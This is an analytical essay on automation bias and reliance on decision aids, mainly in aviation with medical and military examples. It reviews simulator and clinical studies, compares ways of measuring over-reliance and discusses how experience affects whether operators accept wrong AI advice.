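An operator can often check the advice before following or rejecting it. Checking pays when the chance that the advice is wrong, times the loss if it is, exceeds the cost of the time:

p × L > c

The rule assumes that a check would catch the error in time to correct it. If a check would catch only half of such errors, the left side should be halved.

Suppose choosing the wrong airport would cause an hour's delay, and checking takes two minutes. If the advice has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected delay from following it unchecked is six minutes, so the pilot should check. If she has already reached the same answer independently, the chance falls to 2.7% and the expected delay to 1.6 minutes, so she can reasonably skip the check. But if the aid errs only where she does, the chance is 11% and the expected delay is 6.7 minutes, so treating its agreement as independent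 confirmation would lead her to skip a check worth making.

An emergency increases the harm from both a wrong decision and a delay. With an engine out, choosing the wrong airport may kill people, but so may spending minutes on a check. Suppose the wrong choice means a loss of 6,000 on the same scale, and each minute of delay adds 100. The expected loss without a check is 600 and a two-minute check adds 200, so the pilot should still check. If there is a fire on board and each minute adds 500, the same check adds 1,000 and she should act without it. A ten-second look at a second gauge would add only about 83, though, so it is still well worth doing. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a pilot may have time for a short check even when she has no time for a longer one.

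The rule also gives a standard for judging complacency. A captain who skips a check that would do more harm than it could prevent is not complacent, even if the aid turns out to be wrong.

People do seem to consider effort and stakes to some extent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites research suggesting that people over-rely on an AI less when a correct answer is worth more to them. For example, they are more careful about an email to their boss than about whether a tweet sounds positive, though neither task resembles a decision made during a fire.

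Sometimes an operator should follow advice that is probably wrong, because ignoring it would be far more harmful if it turned out to be right. If a warning of terrain ahead is false nine times in ten, the crew should still climb at once, because an unnecessary climb only burns a little fuel, while ignoring a real warning may destroy the aircraft. A researcher who counted the nine needless climbs as overreliance would be criticising a sound policy.

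### What the measures count

Researchers cannot observe reliance directly, so they infer it from people's decisions. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to do this. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer, saw the advice and then had a chance to revise. Comparing the two answers shows the influence of the advice, but pilots seldom record a first answer in flight, and recording one may make people less willing to change their minds. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices.

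*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one common measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. To study errors, researchers can count only the cases where the aid is wrong and disagrees with the person's first answer. The rate of switching to wrong advice is the share of these cases in which the person adopts the aid's answer. This rate leaves out the benefit of switching to right advice. The pilot who always follows the aid has a rate of 100% and is right 900 times in 1,000, while one who never follows it has the best possible rate, 0%, but is right 800 times.

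Another measure counts how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a correct judgment. When there are only two airports to choose from, this count equals the number of switches to wrong advice, because anyone who initially disagreed with the wrong advice must have been right. With six airports, a pilot may switch from one bad choice to another, which counts as a switch to wrong advice but not as an abandoned correct judgment. The count of abandoned correct judgments may also be low simply because participants made few correct judgments to begin with.

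Both measures leave out cases where the first judgment and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that these cases don't show whether a person relied on the advice. The advice may still do harm, because a pilot who is wrong and gets the same wrong answer from the tablet may stop looking for another. An older approach that Raees and Papangelis describe counts every such case as overreliance, although the pilot might have made the same error alone.

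For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pilot first estimates the cloud base at 2,000 feet, the aid gives 3,000, and she settles on 2,400, she has moved 400 of the 1,000 feet toward the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.4. The formula does not include the true height, so the weight is the same whether the cloud base is at 3,200 feet and she moved too little, or at 1,500 and she should not have moved up at all.

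How far a pilot should move from her first estimate toward an aid's advice depends on which is more accurate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research suggesting that a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway, is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate, and that people average only about 0.3. But 0.5 is best only if both sources are equally accurate. If the pilot's errors are typically twice as large as the aid's, and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight is 0.8, so a high weight doesn't prove that she anchored on the advice.

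An average weight can also mislead. A group averages 0.5 if everyone moves halfway, but also if half of them ignore the aid and half copy it. The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A pilot who says 2,000 feet, hears 2,050 and settles on 2,200 has a weight of 4. Researchers often trim such values to between 0 and 1, which hides how far the pilot moved past the advice.

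### One behaviour, five rates

The pilot who follows the aid in four out of five disagreements abandons 64 of her own correct judgments in 1,000 decisions. Each row below gives a rate that a researcher could accurately report for her.

| 64 overturned judgments as a share of | Number of cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first judgments that met wrong advice | 80 | 80% |
| All cases of wrong advice | 100 | 64% |
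| All her switches to the aid's answer | 208 | 31% |
| All her correct first judgments | 800 | 8% |
| All decisions | 1,000 | 6.4% |

The 80% and the 6.4% describe the same pilot, though they might seem to come from very different ones. The 6.4% also depends heavily on how often the aid errs. If the aid erred in 2% of decisions instead of 10%, the rate would fall to about 1.3% without any change in how the pilot treats advice. Rosbach and colleagues report automation bias in about 7% of pathology experts' aided judgments. They divide by all decisions, so their figure cannot be compared with one that counts only cases of wrong advice.

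Comparisons within one study are safer, as when *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports less automation bias among West Point cadets than among the general public. To compare across studies, researchers need to recalculate the rates on a common basis. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this by counting acceptance only where the person first disagreed with the AI. For datasets with no first judgment, it estimates disagreement from a group that worked without the AI. If 60% of that group disagree with the AI's answer to a case, but only 30% of the people who saw the advice do, then the advice changed the answers of half of the people who would otherwise have disagreed. This assumes that the two groups would have answered alike without the advice.

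### Compared with no aid

A study also needs a group without the aid, because people make errors on their own. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students, rather than experts, prescribed drugs in simulated cases. Each case included one drug that was dangerous for the patient. The students missed the problem 77.8% of the time when the software failed to flag that drug, and 49.1% of the time when they had no software checks. The faulty software therefore accounted for about 29 of the 77.8 percentage points.

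Nearly all the commission errors, by contrast, came from the software. When it wrongly flagged a safe drug, the students left the drug out in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without the software.

The control also helps to show whether the software is worth using. When the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug, students missed it only 8.3% of the time. On these figures, the software would reduce missed errors overall if it worked in more than about 41% of cases. That calculation leaves out the harm from false alerts and assumes that students would trust an unreliable system as much as a reliable one.

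Some studies compare wrong advice with right advice instead. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The right suggestions may have helped the radiologists do better than they would have alone, so the 60-point fall may overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with having no aid.

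Before-and-after comparisons can also include changes that the advice didn't cause. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, reports that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Some people change their answer on a second look whatever the advice, and having another group look twice without advice would show how many.

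## How does an aid lead a skilled pilot into error?

A wrong message from an aid does little harm if the pilot checks the instrument that contradicts it. In most of the experiments that established automation bias, such an instrument was working and in view, yet many people still followed the aid. They either never looked at the instrument, looked without taking in its reading, or took in the reading but gave it too little weight. Researchers disagree about how much each of these failures matters.

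### Attention moves elsewhere

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both complacency and automation bias to how operators divide their attention. Suppose an engine monitor has reported every fault correctly for a year. The captain reasonably comes to trust it. She always has other tasks, such as talking to a controller or setting up an approach, so she spends less time checking the engine gauges. The monitor is right again on the next flight, and because skipping checks did no harm, she skips more. Noticing a failure would make her check more often, but she is less likely to notice one because she now checks less.

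On this account, a very reliable aid can be more dangerous when it fails than a mediocre one, because people who use a monitor that goes wrong every week stay alert.

Even when a pilot does look at the readings, she may not take them in. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which some people followed a wrong diagnosis after calling up the readings that contradicted it. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) describes a display that can lead to this error. On one Airbus control panel, "-33" meant a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode and at 3,300 feet per minute in another. A pilot who glances at the panel to confirm the descent sees the expected number either way. Mosier thinks experience can make this worse, because an experienced pilot has a stronger expectation of what the panel will show.

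The aid's message also changes what the operator looks for. A crew that has just read "engine fire" looks for signs of fire instead of scanning the gauges with an open mind, and a slightly high temperature that would have seemed insignificant a minute earlier may now seem to fit. This is confirmation bias, but the initial belief came from the aid rather than the crew.

There is some direct evidence that the tasks compete. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while a display alerted them to conflicting traffic. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots obeyed them less and tracked better, as one would expect if both tasks drew on the same supply of attention. But competition between tasks can't be the whole cause of automation bias, because a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Wrong With Automation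 Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), found the bias in medical work with no second task, such as reading a scan or interpreting a heart trace.

### The engine that was not on fire

In an early simulator study, Mosier and her colleagues had pilots deal with an engine fire using either an automated checklist or a traditional one. The automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots who used it shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used the traditional checklist. The aid therefore accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

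In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots who normally flew highly automated aircraft. Each flew alone in a simulator. Now and then the automation failed without an alert, for example by not loading a new altitude, although the displays showed the discrepancy. The pilots missed a little over half of these failures. They also received a message that an engine was on fire while its other indications were normal, and most shut the engine down.

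The researchers then asked the pilots to explain the shutdown. Pilots cited several other indications that they remembered as confirming the fire. Mosier reports that none of those indications had been present. She calls this "phantom memory".

The false memory could have arisen in two ways. The message may have brought the whole pattern of an engine fire to mind, so that the pilots believed at the time they had seen the rest of it. Or they may have acted on the message alone and filled in the missing evidence later, when asked to justify their decision. Researchers cannot tell from a debriefing which happened. Either is a reason for caution about studies that rely on experts' memories of their decisions, including the interviews with fire commanders.

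Mosier and colleagues also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

The experiment's one serious gap is that nobody flew without the automation, so it is unclear how many of the altitude failures the pilots would have missed anyway.

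### The same gauges without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick filled that gap in 1999 with the experiment on 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft symbol passed a point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight sessions. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

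Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Skitka reports that only one student followed none of them and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students could have avoided these errors just by looking at another part of the same screen.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) concluded that the gap should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpit design. But the aid helped considerably in the 88 events it handled correctly. Students who had it responded correctly to 83 of them on average, compared with 72 for those without it. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, averaging 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7.

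The aid in this experiment was wrong in 12% of events. It raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 51 when it was wrong, averaged over both kinds of failure. At those rates, it would stop improving accuracy overall once it was wrong in about one event in five. This estimate assumes that students would treat a worse aid in the same way and that every event matters equally. The second assumption would be a poor one in an aircraft, where missing a fire is much more serious than missing a radio call.

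A simple shift of attention does not explain the results well. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the students without it, but they did not. They also did not find the session easier. Nothing the researchers measured showed a benefit from any attention the aid freed.

### A shortcut, or too much trust?

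Mosier and Skitka attribute the mental shortcut in their definition to people's tendency to avoid effort. Parasuraman and Manzey lean toward a rival explanation, that people trust the aid more than it deserves. They describe complacency and automation bias as conscious or unconscious responses to overtrust.

The two accounts differ on how the pilot handles evidence that contradicts the aid. If she is taking a shortcut, she hasn't looked at the evidence, and putting it in front of her should help. If she trusts the aid too much, she may see the conflict and still side with the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when the operator follows the aid without consulting readily available evidence against it, and strong when the operator has attended to that evidence and follows the aid anyway.

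The student experiment offers evidence both for and against the view that people follow an aid's wrong instructions because they trust it too much. On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid but still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions, so they don't seem to have had too much faith in it. However, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges, tended to make more errors (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). Students who thought the aid erred more often tended to make fewer errors. (Skitka's text gives the opposite conclusion, apparently because a high estimate of the aid's errors was misread as high perceived reliability.) The students answered all these questions after the task, so following the aid may have shaped their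 beliefs rather than the other way round.

The two forms may be reconciled by how hard the evidence is to get. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe some of Skitka's work, when people had all the relevant data in front of them, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they would follow a computer against the data. When people had to search for the data, that belief mattered much less than vigilance and effort. A pilot with a contradictory gauge beside the message would then be prone mainly to the strong form, and one who has to page through three screens to find the gauge would be prone mainly to the weak form.

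The clearest evidence for the strong form comes from outside aviation. Klingbeil and colleagues had people decide whether to cooperate with a stranger after studying that person's earlier choices. Among those who had judged the stranger very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated anyway. When they received advice to cooperate that the researchers labelled as coming from an AI, 44% did. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These people had already reached a view, and the AI label led many of them to act against it. However, the game differs greatly from an engine fire, where the pilot has training and a procedure.

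In the thousand airport decisions, the pilot did better by deferring to the aid with the better record, so a person who doubts her own judgment may be right to defer too, and calling this a bias may be wrong. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is calibrated depends on how well the system performs in the situation, not on how confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has little data on applicants with irregular incomes. When he meets such an applicant, he ignores this specific reason for doubt and accepts the system's high-risk label because it has usually been right.

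This reply works for the loan officer because he knows about the weakness. It works less well for someone who has only a hunch and a single conflicting reading to weigh against a long record of success. Following the aid after seeing contrary evidence is an error only if that evidence was the better guide. It plainly was in the case of the false engine fire, and it seems to have been in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. The participants, who were medical experts rather than operators, replaced their own estimate with the AI's 67 times, improving the result in 29 cases and overturning a correct estimate in 38.

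### When the aid proposes the action

An aid that proposes a complete plan has more influence over what the pilot considers than a fire message, which leaves the response to the pilot.

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) starts from the problem that planning software is brittle. Its model of the world is incomplete, so it can fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. A common suggestion was to have the computer and a person solve the problem together, so the person could catch what the software missed. In the study, described in *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning* (Layton, Smith and colleagues, 1992), thirty airline pilots replanned flights in a simulation, each using one of three versions of a tool.

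With the simplest version, pilots sketched a new route and the computer calculated consequences such as fuel use and arrival time. The second version also let them set conditions, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask the computer for a route that met them. The third proposed a route by itself as soon as a problem came up. All three let pilots sketch as many alternatives as they liked.

When the computer suggested a poor route, pilots who saw it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had only sketched routes themselves, and they tended to explore fewer alternatives, even though both groups had the same sketching tools and experience. The suggestion seems to have affected how they saw the weather as well as how hard they searched. Someone who starts with a finished route checks whether the storms rule it out, and a route with little margin can pass that test. Human review therefore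 did not reliably make up for the software's brittleness.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two forms of the same advice. They chose in-flight icing because ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall but need nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power for wing ice, but pulls back and retracts the flaps for tailplane ice, so a wrong diagnosis can make things much worse.

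Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed what to do about it. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling. Inaccurate information made both groups do worse than the pilots with no aid, particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

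A likely reason is that the status display leaves the pilot to work out the response herself. To get from "ice on the tail" to "pull back", she has to think about what tail ice does to an aircraft, and she may notice that this aircraft is behaving differently. A command skips that step, which is also why it is quicker to follow when it is right. The size of the difference is uncertain because the groups had only nine people each, but in both this experiment and the flight-planning one, wrong advice did more damage the closer it came to a finished decision.

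### False alarms and missed events

An aid that warns of danger can give a false alarm or miss a real danger. Two aids can have the same overall accuracy even if one gives only false alarms and the other only misses dangers, and their users learn different habits.

Suppose a drone operator has 100 encounters, 50 of them dangerous, and a collision warning that is right in 70 of the 100. If all 30 errors are false alarms, the warning sounds in 80 encounters, of which 50 are dangerous, and is silent only when there is no danger. If all 30 errors are misses, it sounds in 20 encounters, all dangerous, but 30 of the 80 in which it is silent are dangerous too. A sensible operator would doubt the first warning when it sounds and the second when it is silent.

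Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone, collision avoidance task*, tested 68 participants with aids prone to either misses or false alarms. They measured compliance and reliance, which here mean agreeing with the aid when it gives a signal and agreeing with it when it gives none. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, explains the difference with a smoke detector: leaving the building when it sounds is compliance, and staying put when it is quiet is reliance. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms.

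Earlier studies had found the same pattern, but they had a possible flaw. A false alarm is normally loud and a miss is silent, so people might have reacted differently to the two only because false alarms are easier to notice. Jackson and colleagues made both errors equally noticeable, and people still reacted differently to them.

Participants' trust, however, fell by a similar amount whichever type of error the aid made, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown that one group was ignoring alarms and the other was doubting the aid when it stayed silent. According to Yamani, trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. This is a problem for any account that attributes automation bias entirely to trust. Whether a person checks a quiet aid may depend more on attention and workload than on their opinion of the aid.

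The two kinds of aid therefore lead to different accidents. When an aid gives many false alarms, the operator responds late or not at all to a real one. When an aid misses many events, an operator who has learned about the misses has to keep watching the raw data, which takes up much of the time the aid was supposed to save. An operator who hasn't learned about them makes omission errors.

In real flying, it is very hard to learn how often an aid misses dangers. Yamani calls the error rates of around 30% in these experiments unrealistically high, and dangerous encounters are also far rarer than one in two. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous. An aid that catches every danger but sounds in 1% of safe encounters will give about ten false alarms for each real one, and its users will soon notice. If an aid instead misses half of all dangers, the encounter will still be safe about 1,999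 of every 2,000 times it stays silent, so its users may work with it for years before they discover the misses.

### A wrong position and no warning

Some failures trigger no warning. An attacker can broadcast fake satellite signals strong enough to drown out the real ones, so that an aircraft's GPS receiver calculates a false position. If the deception is good enough, the pilot sees an ordinary display with wrong numbers on it.

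In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) staged three such failures for 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft. In the first, false guidance drew them toward the wrong one of two airports at Fort Myers, Florida. In the second, they were approaching Tampa in poor visibility when the guidance shifted toward the parallel runway and the speed reading rose. In the third, the speed reading fell to zero soon after take-off. The researchers had switched off every backup that might have raised an alert, and there was no air traffic controller.

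The students took an average of 47 seconds to respond. They spent about 71% of their looking time on the main flight data, where the false numbers were. The moving map showed the aircraft's true path in the first scenario, and the engine instruments were correct throughout. All of the students seemed at first to blame a failed radio or navigation instrument, which was a fair guess but didn't always lead to the right action. Some treated the low speed reading as a real loss of speed. The researchers classed some responses as dangerous, including a steep dive to regain airspeed.

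The study shows that pilots can fail to use correct data elsewhere in the cockpit when nothing prompts them to compare sources. It cannshow how much an alert would have helped, because none of the participants had one. Two of the scenarios are also unrealistic as GPS attacks, because aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure, not satellite signals.

Durieux and colleagues report that the most advanced students responded about ten seconds sooner than the beginners, 42 seconds against 52, and that the effect of experience was highly significant. The significance test appears to be mistaken. Its reported value, 221.90, is almost exactly what one gets by comparing the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, as if both were measurements of the same thing. The difference may be real, but that test does not establish it. The researchers also recorded signs of confirmation bias,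 anchoring and overconfidence, and they acknowledge the limits of this part. One analyst coded each student "yes" or "no", and nobody has shown that the codes measure those biases.

### From fixed rules to learned models

Most of these aids followed rules written by engineers or gave errors planted by experimenters. The results are still relevant to machine learning, because much of the effect comes from how the operator responds. A captain pays less attention to the gauges because the monitor has been right for a year, regardless of how the monitor works. A single line of text produced the phantom memories. The people who changed their minds in the cooperation game were responding to the label "AI", with no system they could inspect. Crews are probably susceptible to the same effects with a learned aid.

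These error rates may not carry over to learned models. The students who followed 65% of wrong instructions had gauges that were always right, and they knew it. Mosier similarly writes that engineers have removed most of the uncertainty from modern cockpit instruments, so a pilot can normally believe them when they are all consistent and knows that something is wrong when they are not. An operator using a learned model may have no such check. If the model estimates how likely a radar contact is to be hostile, or how crowded an airport will be in forty minutes, no gauge shows the true answer. Following a wrong estimate of this kind would still be an error, but Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias, because their definition requires contradicting evidence that the operator could reasonably have used.

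A learned model also tends to fail at different times from the aids used in experiments. Experimenters spread the failures through the session, so an aid's behaviour in the first half was a fair guide to the second. A learned model tends to fail in unfamiliar conditions, which the crew will often have rarely met either, and their trust will rest on its good record in ordinary flights. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, wrong advice did the most harm in unfamiliar conditions, but the researchers decided when the advice would be wrong. With a learned model, unfamiliar conditions could make wrong advice both more frequent and more harmful.

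Older aids also gave little justification for their advice, while some learned systems can produce a fluent explanation for any recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people learned that an aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why the aid might err increased their trust in it.

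## Does experience protect an operator from wrong AI advice?

An experienced pilot has more knowledge than a novice to help her spot a wrong recommendation, such as how the gauges behave when an engine is on fire and which airports fill up when a neighbouring one closes. But experience also teaches people which checks they can skip, as it did for the captain whose engine monitor had always been right. Those who shut down a healthy engine in Mosier's simulator were airline pilots.

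An operator who ignored every recommendation would never follow wrong advice, so a low rate of following it doesn't show which effect is stronger. Experience protects an operator only if she rejects wrong advice and still takes correct advice. Researchers have measured how often operators reject wrong advice much better than how often they take correct advice.

### Cadets and civilians

The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* ran twice, in 2022 with members of the public in nine countries and in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. To make the groups comparable, the researchers kept only the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

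Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. They had a guide to three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They first did five practice trials with feedback and no time limit. They then did ten real trials with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the first five of these, a careful person could still work out the answer from what was visible. In the last five, one feature was completely hidden.

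In most trials, participants gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested for these conditions or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so even the "extensively tested" adviser was right only about half the time.

On the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). But the AI was wrong in only about half of all these trials. When it was wrong, the estimated probability of switching was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and views on AI. These estimates describe the same errors as the raw percentages, so they are not extra evidence.

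The researchers suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and AI has given the cadets better calibrated trust. Some of the evidence supports this. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and were less inclined to think it more accurate than humans. They also switched nearly twice as often for the adviser described as extensively tested as for the one described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. That was a sensible response to the descriptions, although they gave no indication of which advice was right.

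But the cadets were also better at the task. During practice, which had no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, and the public identified 52%. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would average 50%, and the typical member of the public did only slightly better than that. Someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer his own answer to the AI's. If he switches to the AI's answer, it counts as automation bias, even though he had no good grounds for his first answer.

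The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. This is some evidence against skill as the explanation, but five practice trials measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment removes only part of skill's effect. The model also provides no evidence that knowledge of AI explains the gap. After adjustment for group, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The relationship may be curved, however, and this kind of model could miss that. An earlier analysis of the full public sample of 9,000 adults found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have.

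Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart. People's attitudes to AI may well have changed between 2022 and 2025, even though, as the researchers argue, the task of identifying an aircraft from a chart had not. By 2025 a cadet had probably seen a chatbot confidently state something false, which a student in 2022 probably hadn't. The researchers accept that some of the cadets' familiarity with AI comes from this wider exposure. The cadets were also mostly men, all at one American institution, and took part for course credit.

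The cadets were not experienced either. Their average age was under 23, and they had not yet been commissioned. The experiment compares trainees with untrained people of the same age, so it provides little evidence about an air-defence officer with fifteen years at a console.

### Did the cadets reject good advice?

The researchers also report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. These figures are misleading because they include every trial in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, even if the participant had agreed with the AI all along.

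The number of trials shows that the researchers cannot have left out those where the cadet and the AI agreed. The 236 cadets did five easier trials each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes about 519, almost exactly the 516 trials in the analysis. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI confirm it and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms. The AI was right in about 258 of the 516 trials. If the 229 cases of "aversion" were real rejections, cadets would have rejected correct advice nine times in ten, which is impossible for a group that mostly had the right answer to begin with.

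A rough correction is possible, assuming the AI was right in exactly half the trials and participants' first answers were as accurate as in practice.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of those who first disagreed with it (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |
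| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice, share of those who first disagreed with it (rough estimate) | 50% | 80% |

On these estimates, the cadets took right advice that contradicted them about half the time and wrong advice about a tenth of the time. They seem to have been able to tell good advice from bad, which would mean that they were less averse than the public, rather than equally averse. But the cadets' figure in the last row could easily move by fifteen or twenty points if the AI was right in a few more or a few fewer than half the trials.

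The public's figures are also suspicious, because they imply that people took wrong advice more readily than right advice. They may have learned from the feedback during practice, so that their first answers in the real trials were right more than 52% of the time. If they were right 65% of the time, they would have switched in about 28% of disagreements whether the advice was right or wrong, as one would expect of people who couldn't tell the difference.

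### Five months or many years of practice

Studies of radiologists compare people with very different amounts of practice at the same task, although radiologists are not expert operators. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

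When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and the very experienced 45.5%. The 11 radiologists in the inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group's rate was more than double theirs, but it still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

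Part of the improvement may not come from resisting advice. The very experienced radiologists might have rated these mammograms more accurately than the others even without AI, and these figures don't include unaided reading. The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestion was right, between 79.7% and 82.3%, but right suggestions may have helped the weaker readers most. The researchers also made the AI wrong far more often than the systems hospitals use, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

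A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Without the AI, the three experience groups rated nearly the same share of these scans as unremarkable, between 60% and 63.3%. With the AI's false marks, the share fell to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and 46.7% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

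Since the groups started at the same level, the difference seems to come from how they treated the mark. But each group contributed only 30 readings, apparently from three people, so a single careful veteran could have changed the result considerably.

The false marks were also ones an expert could recognise as wrong. One was on a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off, and another was on an artery that splits in two and rejoins. Both can look like an aneurysm to someone who has seen few such arteries. An experienced reader can look at the marked spot and recognise what is there, much as the fire commanders recognised a familiar type of fire. A suggested BI-RADS category doesn't mark a spot, so the reader has to judge the whole image again to check it.

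Experience may offer less protection when the AI fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers can examine and dismiss a false mark, but when the AI misses a cancer, they have to search an image that it has implicitly passed as normal. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases on which the AI made errors.

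### Fighter crews and ground controllers

Experts might be especially prone to algorithm aversion, since they have more confidence in their own methods and in the people they work with.

Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, compared 37 French student military pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons. The operational crew averaged 38 years old and had flown real close air support missions, attacking ground targets near friendly troops. A soldier on the ground, called a joint terminal attack controller, often guides the aircraft to the target on these missions.

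In each of 64 trials, participants read a description of a target and saw two aerial images of different places, one from a ground controller and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Both images fitted the description, and the researchers had paired them so that neither was the more obvious choice. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants had five seconds to choose.

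| Stated reliability | Students choosing the human | Operational crew choosing the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human higher | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI higher | 37% | 28% |

When the two sources were equally reliable, the operational crew clearly preferred the human. The students leaned the same way, but their preference (p = 0.07) and the difference between the groups (p = 0.08) could both be due to chance. The researchers had instead predicted that older and more experienced crew would favour the AI.

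Choosing between two equally reliable sources sacrifices no reliability, at least on the stated figures, so a preference there does not establish that aversion grows with experience. Aversion does harm when the AI is the better source. If the drone is 90% reliable and the controller 70%, someone who picks the controller's image gives up 20 percentage points of reliability. The operational crew made that mistake in 28% of the trials where the AI was more reliable and the students in 37%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over all the trials in which one source was better, the operational crew chose the better one significantly more often than the students did.

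Both groups still had some bias toward the human. The operational crew chose the less reliable source in 28% of trials when that source was the controller, but in only 11% when it was the drone. The students did so in 37% and 24% of trials, respectively. So the experts followed the reliability figures more closely than the students, but were at least as biased toward the human.

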